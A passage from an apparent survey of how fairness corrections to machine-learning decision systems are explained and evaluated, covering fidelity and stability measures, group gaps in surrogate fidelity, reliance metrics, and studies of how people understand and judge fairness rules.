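Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) make that kind of before-and-after comparison in *Shapley meets Rawls*. Their method builds on Begley and colleagues' idea. It gives each group its own Shapley value for a measure such as the true positive rate, divides that value among the inputs, and tests whether each input contributes differently to the two groups. They applied it to US census records before and after Hardt and colleagues' randomised equalised-odds correction.

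| Contribution to the true positive rate | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Education | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Hours worked | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Marital status | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Total | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The totals are on the method's own scale, not percentages. Before the correction, age and working hours contributed much more for men than for women. Afterwards, no difference between the sexes was statistically significant. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues present this as a check that their method detects when a model's unfairness has been removed.

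The columns also show that the correction closed the gap mostly by lowering the men's total. The men's figures moved until they matched the women's, which changed little. The lender in the earlier example likewise equalised its error rates mainly by making its decisions about men less accurate. An operator that published only the new contributions would give the impression that age and working hours had never mattered much for anyone. A man whom the correction had moved to the unfavourable class would also need the old contributions, but they would show him only what happened to men on average, because the correction selected men at random.

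## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Researchers can measure the quality of an explanation, whether of a decision or of a correction, in two ways. They can calculate properties of the explanation, such as how closely it matches the model, or they can give it to people and observe how they use it.

The usual scheme for sorting these tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most evaluations relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they divided tests into three kinds. In an application-grounded test, real users do their real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications. A human-grounded test simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and uses a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such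 as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such stand-ins were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them.

### Measures without people

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected measures of this last kind from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. The measures of fidelity, stability and sparsity matter most for bias corrections.

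Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Many explanations take the form of a surrogate, a simple model E that imitates the real system B. Its fidelity over N cases is

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

Researchers can measure how well a surrogate explains a model by the share of the model's decisions that the surrogate reproduces. For a feature attribution, they often alter the inputs that it ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

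Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. A common way to measure its absence is to compare the explanation φ for a case x with those for its neighbours x′:

instability(x) = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Dembinsky and colleagues call this property "continuity". They use "consistency" only for getting the same explanation when the method runs again on the same case.

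Sparsity is brevity. The simplest measure counts the inputs to which an explanation gives any weight.

Good marks for stability and sparsity can be a bad sign once an operator has corrected a model. The invented bank from the first section approves a woman who scores 57 and refuses a man with the same score. If their applications differ only in sex, an explanation that gives both the same reasons is very stable but wrong, because the bank used different cut-offs for men and women. The nurse's output explanation became sparser when her lender cancelled the contribution of job tenure, even though that contribution had decided her case.

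Fidelity has attracted the most attention, with 18 of the 41 groups addressing it directly. But Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures come with a threshold for what counts as good. They also warn that a faithful explanation need not look plausible to people. If an attribution indicates that an applicant gained points for being unmarried, a validator cannot tell by looking at it whether the attribution is wrong or the correction really gives those points.

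### Fidelity where the correction acted

Suppose a correction changes 10 of a lender's 100 decisions. A surrogate for the corrected model matches all 90 decisions that stayed the same, but only 2 of the 10 that changed. Its fidelity is 92% overall but 20% on the decisions the correction changed.

The 92% sounds respectable until we compare it with a surrogate that ignores the correction altogether. The base model itself would match the same 90 decisions and none of the other 10, for a fidelity of 90%. In general, if the correction changes a share c of decisions,

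overall fidelity = (1 − c) × fidelity on unchanged decisions + c × fidelity on changed decisions

Here that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The smaller c is, the less the second term matters. If a correction changed one decision in 100, a surrogate could miss it completely and still score 99%. Overall fidelity is therefore least informative about corrections that change few decisions, which some researchers recommend as the easiest to explain. An operator that has kept its base model can easily avoid the problem by reporting the two figures separately.

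### The shallow-tree test

Few researchers measure the explainability of the correction itself. Di Gennaro and colleagues, whose method COMMOD aims for few and readable changes, test how well a small decision tree can predict whose decisions changed. They label each person 1 if the corrected decision differs from the original and 0 if it does not. They then train a tree of limited depth on these labels and calculate its F1 score:

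F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of changed decisions the tree finds, FP the number of unchanged decisions it wrongly flags, and FN the number of changed decisions it misses. In the example of 100 decisions, a tree that flags 12 people and is right about 8 of them has an F1 score of 16/(16 + 4 + 2), or 0.73. A tree that flags nobody has an accuracy of 90% but an F1 score of 0, so accuracy would be a poor measure here.

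Di Gennaro and colleagues compared COMMOD with FRAPPÉ and with adversarial debiasing, which trains a new model. They chose versions with similar fairness and accuracy, ran each five times on law-school and COMPAS records, and trained trees with depths from 2 to 10 to predict each method's changes. COMMOD's changes were the easiest to predict at every depth on both datasets. The results for the smallest trees matter most to a human reader, because a tree of depth 2 sorts people into at most four segments, while a tree of depth 10 can sort them into as many as 1,024.

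The test detects whether a correction acts on a few segments that a short rule can describe. The invented bank's correction would pass easily. If the tree is given each applicant's sex and score, it can find every changed decision with three questions: whether the applicant is a woman, whether she scores at least 55, and whether she scores below 60. Its F1 score is 1. If a lender instead approves a third of its refused women by lot, a tree does best by flagging all the refused women. It then finds every changed decision but is wrong about two-thirds of the people it flags, for an F1 score of about 0.5. These results depend on the tree's inputs. Without the applicants' sex and scores, even the bank's simple cut-off might be hard for a tree to describe.

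The test is indirect evidence about human understanding, because nobody read the trees. Di Gennaro and colleagues justify it with theoretical work that treats a model as interpretable to the extent that a decision tree can reproduce it. A low score is probably a bad sign, since people would struggle to summarise changes that even a tree of depth 10 cannot capture. A high score shows that a short rule exists, but people might still misread it or find it senseless, like the rule that singled out older defendants in the COMPAS example.

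### Fidelity that differs between groups

Suppose that half of the 100 applicants are women, and that the ten people with changed decisions are all women. The surrogate then reproduces all 50 decisions about men and 42 of the 50 about women. Its fidelity is 100% for men and 84% for women, a difference that the average of 92% does not show.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed two measures of such differences. If F is the overall fidelity and F_g the fidelity for group g, they are

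- the maximum gap from the average, which is the largest value of F − F_g for any group. In the example it is 92 − 84 = 8 percentage points.
- the mean gap between groups, which is the average of |F_g − F_h| over every pair of groups. With only two groups it is their difference, here 16 points.

They also proved a result about what happens when someone judges a system's fairness from its surrogate. If each of the surrogate's decisions equals the system's decision plus an error, then averaging within each group and subtracting gives

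surrogate's parity gap − system's parity gap = difference between the groups' average errors

Suppose the corrected system approves 25 of the 50 men and 25 of the 50 women, and the correction turned ten women's refusals into approvals. The surrogate still predicts a refusal for eight of those ten women, so it approves 50% of men and 34% of women. Anyone who judged the lender by the surrogate would see a 16-point gap that the correction had already removed. Errors in the opposite direction would hide a gap that exists, which is one form of fairwashing, or making an unfair system look fair through its explanations. The theorem is about average errors, so mistakes in both directions can cancel out, and a surrogate can reproduce the parity gap exactly while still being wrong about many individual women.

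Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on records of incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The largest came from LIME's explanations of neural networks. On the bar-exam data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average, and on the income data it differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. On the other two datasets, the gap was below 3 points. The same was true wherever the model was a logistic regression, perhaps because LIME fits linear models and can approximate another linear model well.

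Explanations based on Shapley values were equally faithful for all groups when they used every input, because the inputs' contributions add up to the model's output by construction. Using fewer inputs created gaps between groups and widened LIME's existing gaps. Shortening an explanation can therefore make it less faithful for one group than for another. The minority group did not always get the worst explanations.

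Later work treats these gaps as a general problem. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a separate finding by Dai and colleagues that unequal fidelity is quite common among explanations of neural networks. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses both of Balagopalan and colleagues' measures to study where the gaps come from. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe the same comparison for stability and sparsity, in which researchers compare the average for a protected group with the average for everyone else.

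Some lenders may have a language model write their letters to applicants, and there the usual fidelity formula is hard to apply. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a substitute. The researcher asks the model to justify its decision d, then asks it to justify the opposite decision in the same case, and compares the two texts:

score = 1 − cos(embed(e_d), embed(e_¬d))

The function "embed" turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two matching lists is 1. A score near 0 means the model gives much the same reasons whether it approves or refuses. If women's letters score lower than men's, women are getting more generic reasons than men. A high score does not show the reasons are true, because two different made-up explanations would also score high.

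*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* offers a more general standard, which is that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same kinds of explanation whatever their group:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

This standard works poorly for group cut-offs. The score attributions for the two plumbers in the previous section are identical, so they meet it. A truthful account of the two decisions has to differ between the plumbers, so it fails unless the lender counts group membership as relevant.

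#### How a correction can widen or narrow the gap

A correction can widen the fidelity gap by adding a rule that affects mainly one group, because a surrogate trained on the whole population may miss that rule. A lottery makes this worse, because no surrogate can predict the draw. If a lender approves one in three initially refused women by lot, the most accurate surrogate predicts refusal for all of them and is right for about two-thirds. Its fidelity for men does not suffer if the lender draws lots only for women.

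Corrections can also narrow the fidelity gap by removing behaviour that was hard to imitate for one group. If job tenure affects women's scores in a complicated way and the lender cancels its contribution, women's scores become easier for the surrogate to imitate. Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar effect when they retrained neural networks to be fairer. On the bar-exam data, the parity gap fell from 14 points to 9, and with a decision tree as the surrogate, the average fidelity gap between racial groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. On the intensive-care data, the fidelity gap between the sexes fell only from 2.0 points to 1.6.

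Whether the gaps grew or shrank depended on the measure. The researchers also calculated how well the tree's scores separated the people the model put in one class from those it put in the other. By this measure the gaps grew, from 5.8 to 7.0 points on the bar-exam data and from 3.0 to 4.1 on the intensive-care data. The original figures varied by about two points between runs, so the increases may be due to chance. The models were also retrained, so they are weak evidence about post-hoc corrections. And when the researchers pushed the bar-exam model's parity gap down to about one point, it predicted a pass for more than 99% of people, and a model that gives almost everybody the same answer is easy to imitate for every group.

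### Measures with people

Tests with people record what they can do with an explanation, how they feel about it, or how they act on the system's advice.

| Measure | Sample question or task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Which of these two explanations is better?" | Share who prefer each one |
| Forward simulation | "A woman scores 56. Will the bank approve her?" | Share of outputs predicted correctly |
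| Counterfactual simulation | "What would have to change for the bank to approve this applicant?" | Share of answers that would work |
| Comprehension questions | "True or false: this rule guarantees women and men equal approval rates." | Share of correct answers |
| Self-rated understanding | "I understand this explanation of how the system works." | Level of agreement |
| Satisfaction | "This explanation has sufficient detail." | Level of agreement |
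| Trust | "Do you trust the system's outputs?" | Rating |
| Reliance | Decide, see the system's advice, then decide again | Share of right and wrong advice followed |

The first three are from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, the right answer is what the model does, even if the model is mistaken. Researchers who use it for a correction have to choose their cases carefully, because the informative ones are those on which the base and corrected models disagree. In the example of 100 decisions, there are only ten such cases, so someone who understood the base model perfectly but had never heard of the correction would still predict 90 decisions correctly.

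#### Ratings of understanding and satisfaction

Many of the rating scales in use go back to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The paper assumes that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. It recommends measuring each link in this chain separately. Independent judges use a "goodness checklist" to assess the explanation itself, and users fill in a satisfaction scale after working with the system.

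"Metrics for Explainable AI: Challenges and Prospects" defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand an AI system. It also notes that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to spell out their understanding can correct this. So a researcher who collects only satisfaction ratings may conclude that users understand a system better than they do.

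The original evidence for the satisfaction scale was limited. At a research meeting, 35 participants judged whether its items were suitable. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of topics such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This difference was large but, with so few people, not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also easy to spot because they contained irrelevant details and errors.

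Satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from one that reads well but adds no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 Americans who had to choose the best age for people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice problems, a third of the participants got a useful explanation, a third got an empty one, and a third got none. All of them then solved ten more problems without help. Those who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones, but the two groups reported equal satisfaction. The advantage of useful explanations over no explanation was statistically significant for the bonuses participants earned, but not for the size of their errors.

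The experiment gives operators a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, even though it taught people about pensions and its explanations did not concern a fairness correction. A bank that sends refused applicants a polite but uninformative letter could get the same ratings as one that tells them what to do next.

Comparing studies is also difficult because many researchers write their own questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists custom rating scales among the common tools, alongside established ones such as NASA-TLX, which measures mental workload.

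#### Trust and reliance

According to Hoffman and colleagues, a minimal trust scale has two questions, one on whether people trust the machine's outputs and one on whether they would follow its advice. The Trust in Automation scale, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used in German, is longer. It has six items about trust and five about distrust, each with seven possible answers.

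A high rating does not reveal whether the trust is warranted. For that, a researcher needs to vary how well or how fairly the system works. One simple measure is

average trust in a fair system − average trust in an unfair system

If an explanation raises both averages by the same amount, people trust the systems more but are no better at telling them apart. Hoffman and colleagues add that researchers should measure trust repeatedly, because it changes as people see the system succeed and fail.

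Reliance is what people do with a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance and found three main approaches, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications, sees the system's advice, and decides again. The advice is correct for 80 of the applications.

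| | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 60, and she keeps her answer in all 60 | 12, and she keeps her answer in 6 |
| Officer wrong at first | 20, and she switches to the right answer in 16 | 8, and she keeps her wrong answer in all 8 |

The traditional measures use only her final decisions. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice she ends up following, which is 14 of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice she ends up rejecting, which is 4 of 80, or 5%.

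The appropriateness view, from 2023, counts only the cases in which the officer and the system disagreed at first. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of her own mistakes that she corrected when the system was right, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of her right answers that she kept when the system was wrong, here 6 of 12, or 50%. These figures better reflect the system's influence, because in 8 of the 14 cases that count as over-reliance, the officer had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

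The dominance view, which only two of the studies used, measures whether the system's influence helped or harmed her decisions. Here, that influence led her to correct 16 mistakes and make 6 new ones.

None of these approaches settles what counts as wrong advice when a model has been corrected. When the invented bank lowered its cut-off for women to 55, it approved 17 more women, of whom 8 would repay and 9 would not. If a loan officer overrode the system and refused all 17, she would be right about 9 of them judged by repayment, but she would also have undone the correction. Researchers who study reliance on a corrected model therefore have to state whether they judge decisions by repayment alone or also by the fairness target.

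Ratings are a poor substitute for observing how people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether that reliance is appropriate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both how much participants said they relied on a system and how often they used its predictions, and treated a link between the two as a hypothesis to test.

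Overall scores for appropriate reliance can also be misleading. When a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the overall score. In an experiment last month, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

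### How often researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI published over a decade. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of all the papers found, tested their method on people.

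The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at just 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. The two figures cover different sets of papers, but on either count most researchers who call a method explainable have not tested its explanations with users.

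Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. Studies of reliance have larger samples, averaging about 309 people in Raees and Papangelis's review. But 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so they offer limited guidance on how an experienced loan officer would behave.

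### Measures for applicants, operators and auditors

An international technical specification on explainability (ISO, 2025) describes methods for meeting the objectives of different stakeholders, including industry, policymakers and end users. Its stated scope covers which methods suit which objectives over a system's life, but does not mention a minimum score. An operator therefore still has to decide which measure would show that an explanation has served a particular reader well.

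Counterfactual simulation is the best candidate for measuring how well an explanation serves an applicant. A researcher would ask refused applicants what they would need to change, run the changed applications through the corrected model, and count how many it approves. The researcher should also ask applicants whether the correction affected their own case, and compare the results between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations, and says that no existing metric captures it. Reporting comprehension scores by group would be a first step towards measuring it.

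For an operator's loan officers, the relevant measures are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, judged by a standard that includes the fairness target. The team that maintains the correction needs to know whether its description of the correction is accurate, which it can check by measuring fidelity on the changed decisions. The shallow-tree test would show whether a short description is possible.

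The most direct test of whether an explanation helps auditors find faults would be to give them several systems, some of them unfair in ways the researcher already knows about, and count both the unfair systems they identify and the fair ones they wrongly accuse. Measuring fidelity cannot replace this test. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 variants of explanation methods on models that detect hate speech. It measured how much weight each explanation gave to words that name a race, gender or religion, and how much the model's prediction changed after replacing those words with the names of other groups. With the best methods, these two measures were related closely enough for the explanations to flag biased predictions. But a method's fidelity did not determine how well it detected bias, and the explanations were unreliable for choosing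 the fairer of several models. The study calculated all this automatically, so human auditors might do better or worse. An auditor choosing between two corrections should therefore compare their approval and error rates for each group directly.

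## Whether people understand fairness rules and corrections

Comparing approval and error rates helps only someone who knows what the rates mean. The invented bank lowered women's cut-off to 55 rather than 52 in order to approve equal shares of the women and men who would repay. It cannot explain that choice to a reader who does not understand the rule. Few researchers have tested people's understanding of such rules with questions that have right answers. More often, researchers ask how fair a rule seems or whether people feel they understand a decision.

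### Testing people on the rules

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys. The first presented a version of demographic parity to 147 people as a rule that a manager must follow, without mentioning algorithms. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. If 40 of 100 applicants are women and the company makes ten offers, four must go to women. Participants then answered nine questions, including whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the ten most qualified applicants might include only two women.

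The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about four right. The score seems to measure understanding, since people who explained the rule correctly in their own words averaged 7.7, compared with 4.2 for those who explained it wrongly.

Of the 146 participants who said how they had answered, 57 had relied partly or wholly on their own ideas of a fair decision instead of applying the rule, and their scores averaged less than 5. Saha and colleagues think these people misunderstood the rule rather than objected to it, because the participants who did apply it tended to view it more negatively. An applicant who reads a bank's account of its correction may likewise replace the bank's rule with her own idea of fairness without noticing.

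The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules, illustrated with pictures. The researchers compared scores on one rule, demographic parity, with scores on the other three, after adjusting for education.

| Rule | What must be equal for women and men | Score relative to demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get offers | n/a |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified applicants who get offers | 5 points lower |
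| Equalised odds | Both error rates | 8 points lower |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | 11 points lower |

Only the last difference was significant under the researchers' strict test. The average score across all four rules was 53%, not far above chance.

The rule participants found hardest is equivalent to equal opportunity, because a company that rejects a quarter of its qualified women and a quarter of its qualified men also hires three-quarters of each. Several participants wrote that they did not understand why anyone would reject a qualified candidate, and the researchers believe this confused many participants. So the wording may have caused some of the difficulty. The invented bank could say that it approves 80% of the women and 80% of the men who would repay, rather than that it refuses 20% of each. The survey did not test this positive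 wording.

The ranking of the rules is also less certain than it appears in the table. People's answers to the nine questions in the second survey were not very consistent with one another, so the researchers dropped the worst questions separately for each rule. This left four questions for equal false negative rates and seven or eight for each of the other rules, so participants in effect took different tests.

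Education predicted comprehension better than age, gender or ethnicity did. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. About 43% of the second sample had such a degree, compared with 29% of American adults in the census figures the researchers used, so the general public might score even lower.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the rule. In the first survey, those who felt confident about applying it scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.39). In the second, confidence and score were unrelated, although the typical participant again agreed that they knew how to apply the rule.

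Saha and colleagues hoped that later studies would build on their questions. Six years later, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* that there is no validated test of how people understand fairness measures, and they built a new test. Their 70 participants, half of them human resources (HR) employees and half job seekers, had a median score of 43% after using a dashboard that displayed four such measures. Most of the marks depended on understanding a combined score specific to the dashboard, so the study is not a replication. Still, both tests, taken by different kinds of people, suggest that a short explanation leaves much of a fairness rule unclear.

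### Understanding a rule and rejecting it

In two surveys by Saha and colleagues, people who understood a fairness rule better tended to like it less. In the first, participants who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 on the comprehension questions, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The same pattern appeared in the second, but the correlation was only 0.11, so comprehension accounted for about 1% of the variation in how much people liked a rule. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule see its trade-offs. They also worry that those who understand least will be the least likely to protest.

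A study from March this year looks more closely at why people reject equal treatment of groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two unnamed races. In one scenario, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems on a scale from 1 to 7:

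- one that is 88% accurate for both races
- one that is 83% accurate for both
- one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

The 28 scenarios varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of training data for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference.

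Participants also considered why the groups might differ. When the race with the less accurate model had three or 20 times more training data, so that a shortage of data could not explain the gap, participants mostly rated the unequal system significantly fairer than the equal ones. When that race had less data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. People seem more willing to accept a gap when they think the task is harder for one group than when they suspect somebody collected too little data.

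Tong and colleagues conclude that participants judged parity unfair where the difference was legitimate, but their results show only that participants found parity less fair than the alternative. Participants rated the unequal system clearly fairer than the one that was equal at the average, but the difference between it and the one that was equal at the higher level was mostly not significant by the usual standard. The paper plots the average ratings and gives significance levels but doesn't report effect sizes. The researchers also used a test designed for separate groups of people, although the same people rated every system.

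The sample was small and unusual. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for rushing or answering inconsistently, leaving 85. They recruited mainly through a university's computing department, its graduate dormitories and online groups about data science. No question had a right answer, so the study measured opinions rather than comprehension. It also concerned equal accuracy, whereas most corrections aim to equalise rates of favourable decisions or of particular errors.

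Even so, the result suggests that a clearer explanation would not resolve every objection. The man who scored 58 at the invented bank, like the bus driver who lost his loan, may understand the correction and still object to it. His reason would be that he believes women really do repay less often. Evidence about the cause of the gap might persuade him, for example if the bank could show that its model underrates women because it learned from too few of their records.

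Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found similar resistance to changing a merit-based order. Their 480 participants saw rankings of eight students for scholarships, with each student's grade and either their race or an abstract group such as "purple". Some rankings moved students up or down so that both groups got a fair share of the high places, much as a post-hoc correction does. Participants consistently preferred rankings that followed the grades, even when these put every member of one group above every member of the other.

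Participants were generally more tolerant when the grades were close together. They found rankings of students with grades between 90 and 100 fairer than equivalent rankings of students with grades between 60 and 100, although the difference was not significant in every comparison. By the same logic, a lender might find it easier to defend a five-point gap between cut-offs than a 20-point gap.

The participants' comments suggest how a correction looks to someone who does not know its purpose. Some saw students with lower grades ranked above students with higher grades and suspected racism or other discrimination. Others accepted that a student's social and economic background could justify changing the ranking, but wanted the school district to be more open about when such factors had affected it. Alkhathlan and colleagues collected only ratings and comments, so they cannot tell how many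 of the critics understood the purpose of the adjusted rankings.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, come closest to separating disagreement from misunderstanding. Their 109 participants, all with a background in science or engineering, judged an employment agency that used predictions to decide which job seekers to send to a coaching programme. Participants answered control questions about the two types of error, chose one of four measures for comparing white and Black job seekers, and had to calculate it correctly before continuing. They then rated the fairness of the agency's decisions from 1 to 7.

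| Measure | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Participants who chose it | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the predictions | 77% | 72% | 25 | 4.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 78% | 69% | 48 | 3.4 |
| Demographic parity | 88% | 67% | 22 | 3.0 |
| Share of all job seekers who got coaching and then found work | 69% | 46% | 14 | 2.5 |

No measure had majority support, even among people who could all do the arithmetic. Everyone judged the same decisions, but those who had calculated a measure with a larger gap tended to find the decisions less fair. Participants picked their own measures, so differences between the people who picked each one may explain some of this. But the result suggests that an operator could make its decisions seem fairer by reporting whichever measure shows the smallest gap, even to readers who understand that measure perfectly.

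The researchers also guided half of the participants through two questions before they chose: how much each outcome benefits a job seeker, and whether people who would go on to find work deserve the places more. The guided group chose a different mix of measures from the unguided group. The rule a person prefers can therefore depend on how it is introduced.

The fairness rule people prefer also depends on the setting, as earlier work reviewed by Kandul and colleagues shows. People's judgements about crime and cancer prediction mostly fitted demographic parity. For bail decisions, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates. For the screening of job candidates, people rated equal opportunity and equalised odds as fairer than demographic parity. An operator therefore can't find a rule its customers will accept just by looking up the most popular one.

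### Telling users about an adjustment

People learn that a system has adjusted its results for fairness in only a few studies, some of them on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or jobs. These adjustments often protect the people whose work or requests the system lists, such as film-makers or borrowers, and may therefore make the results worse for the user.

Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students, half of them in computing or related subjects, for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*. They used Kiva as an example, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers with little access to banks. A fairness adjustment on such a site might give more prominence to borrowers from regions that lenders tend to overlook.

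Very few of the students had considered whether recommendations were fair to the people being recommended. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them, but most were still unsure how a fairness goal would change what they saw. Some thought an adjustment would be manipulative if the site used it to steer them. One wanted the site to say briefly that it had changed the list, then leave the choice to the user without highlighting any entries.

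Sonboli and colleagues recommend that an explanation define the fairness goal, give the organisation's reasons for it and avoid pushing users towards a particular choice. The first two resemble the fairness target and the justification in the account the nurse's lender might give her. The third matters less to the nurse, who has no choice to make, than to a loan officer who can override the system. These recommendations reflect what students said they wanted, and the researchers did not write an explanation and test whether anyone understood it. They also acknowledge that students talking face to face about a charitable lender may have exaggerated their interest in fairness.

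Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, tested a real adjustment. They asked 500 people in Brazil, mostly young women from a book-review website, to rate some films, and then showed each person ten recommendations. For some participants, the researchers re-ranked a finished list so that its mix of famous and obscure films, or of expensive and cheap ones, better matched the person's ratings. They call this calibration, but it is unrelated to matching scores to repayment rates. The re-ranking replaced about two of the ten films.

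Some participants also saw a one-sentence notice that their recommendations might include lesser-known films, films with smaller budgets, or both. The notice did not mention fairness, and one group saw it above an unadjusted list. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the recommendations were generally fair.

| List | Average rating without a notice | Average rating with a notice |
|---|---|---|
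| Not adjusted | 5.54 | 6.12 |
| Adjusted for budget | 5.53 | 5.98 |
| Adjusted for popularity | 5.97 | 5.76 |

Participants gave the highest fairness rating to the system that had made no adjustment and only displayed the notice. The notice raised its rating by 0.58 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Alves and colleagues say that participants "unduly" gave this system credit for fairness. The notice did not significantly change how strongly participants agreed that they understood why the system had recommended the films.

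In the study by Alves and colleagues, adjusting for popularity significantly raised the fairness rating without any notice, from 5.54 to 5.97, and adding a notice to that adjustment did not raise it further. These figures do not fully fit their summary, which says that the adjustment affected perceived fairness only when the system explained it. The finding that a sentence about fair-sounding features can raise perceived fairness on its own is better supported. A lender could get the same benefit from a line about its commitment to equal access, whether or not it had corrected anything. However, the study used film recommendations, which matter much less than loans, and someone whose application has just failed may read such a line more sceptically.

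All these ratings are self-reported. The researchers did not ask participants whether the system had changed their list, which films it had added or by what rule. They could have marked the answers right or wrong, because they knew which films the adjustment had added.

### Whether the style of explanation matters

A refused applicant usually also gets an output explanation, and its style might affect whether the decision seems just. In 2018, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, compared four styles using invented decisions about loans, car insurance, promotions and frozen bank accounts:

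- input influence, a form of feature attribution
- sensitivity, a form of counterfactual explanation
- case-based, which describes a similar person from the past and what happened to them
- demographic, which gives the share of people of the same sex, age group and so on who got the favourable outcome.

In the main online experiment, 325 people each read 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. They rated whether they understood how the system had reached the decision, whether it had considered appropriate factors, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation made little difference, except to ratings of the factors and, for loans only, of the fairness of the process.

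Binns and colleagues then showed 65 other people one applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time, style affected most of the ratings. Case-based explanations got the worst ratings, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. The researchers suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and focus on the facts of each case, whereas people who see several styles side by side notice the differences easily.

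Most applicants get one letter from one lender, so their situation is closer to the first experiment. A lender that chooses its letter style by showing customers several drafts together may therefore overestimate how much the preferred draft will help. The second experiment better describes someone who applies to several lenders and compares their replies.

In both experiments, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they understood the process, but neither experiment tested whether they did. Binns and colleagues say that they were not studying how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic. People who felt that they understood the process also tended to think it fair (a correlation of 0.40), but this does not show that they were right about how the system worked.

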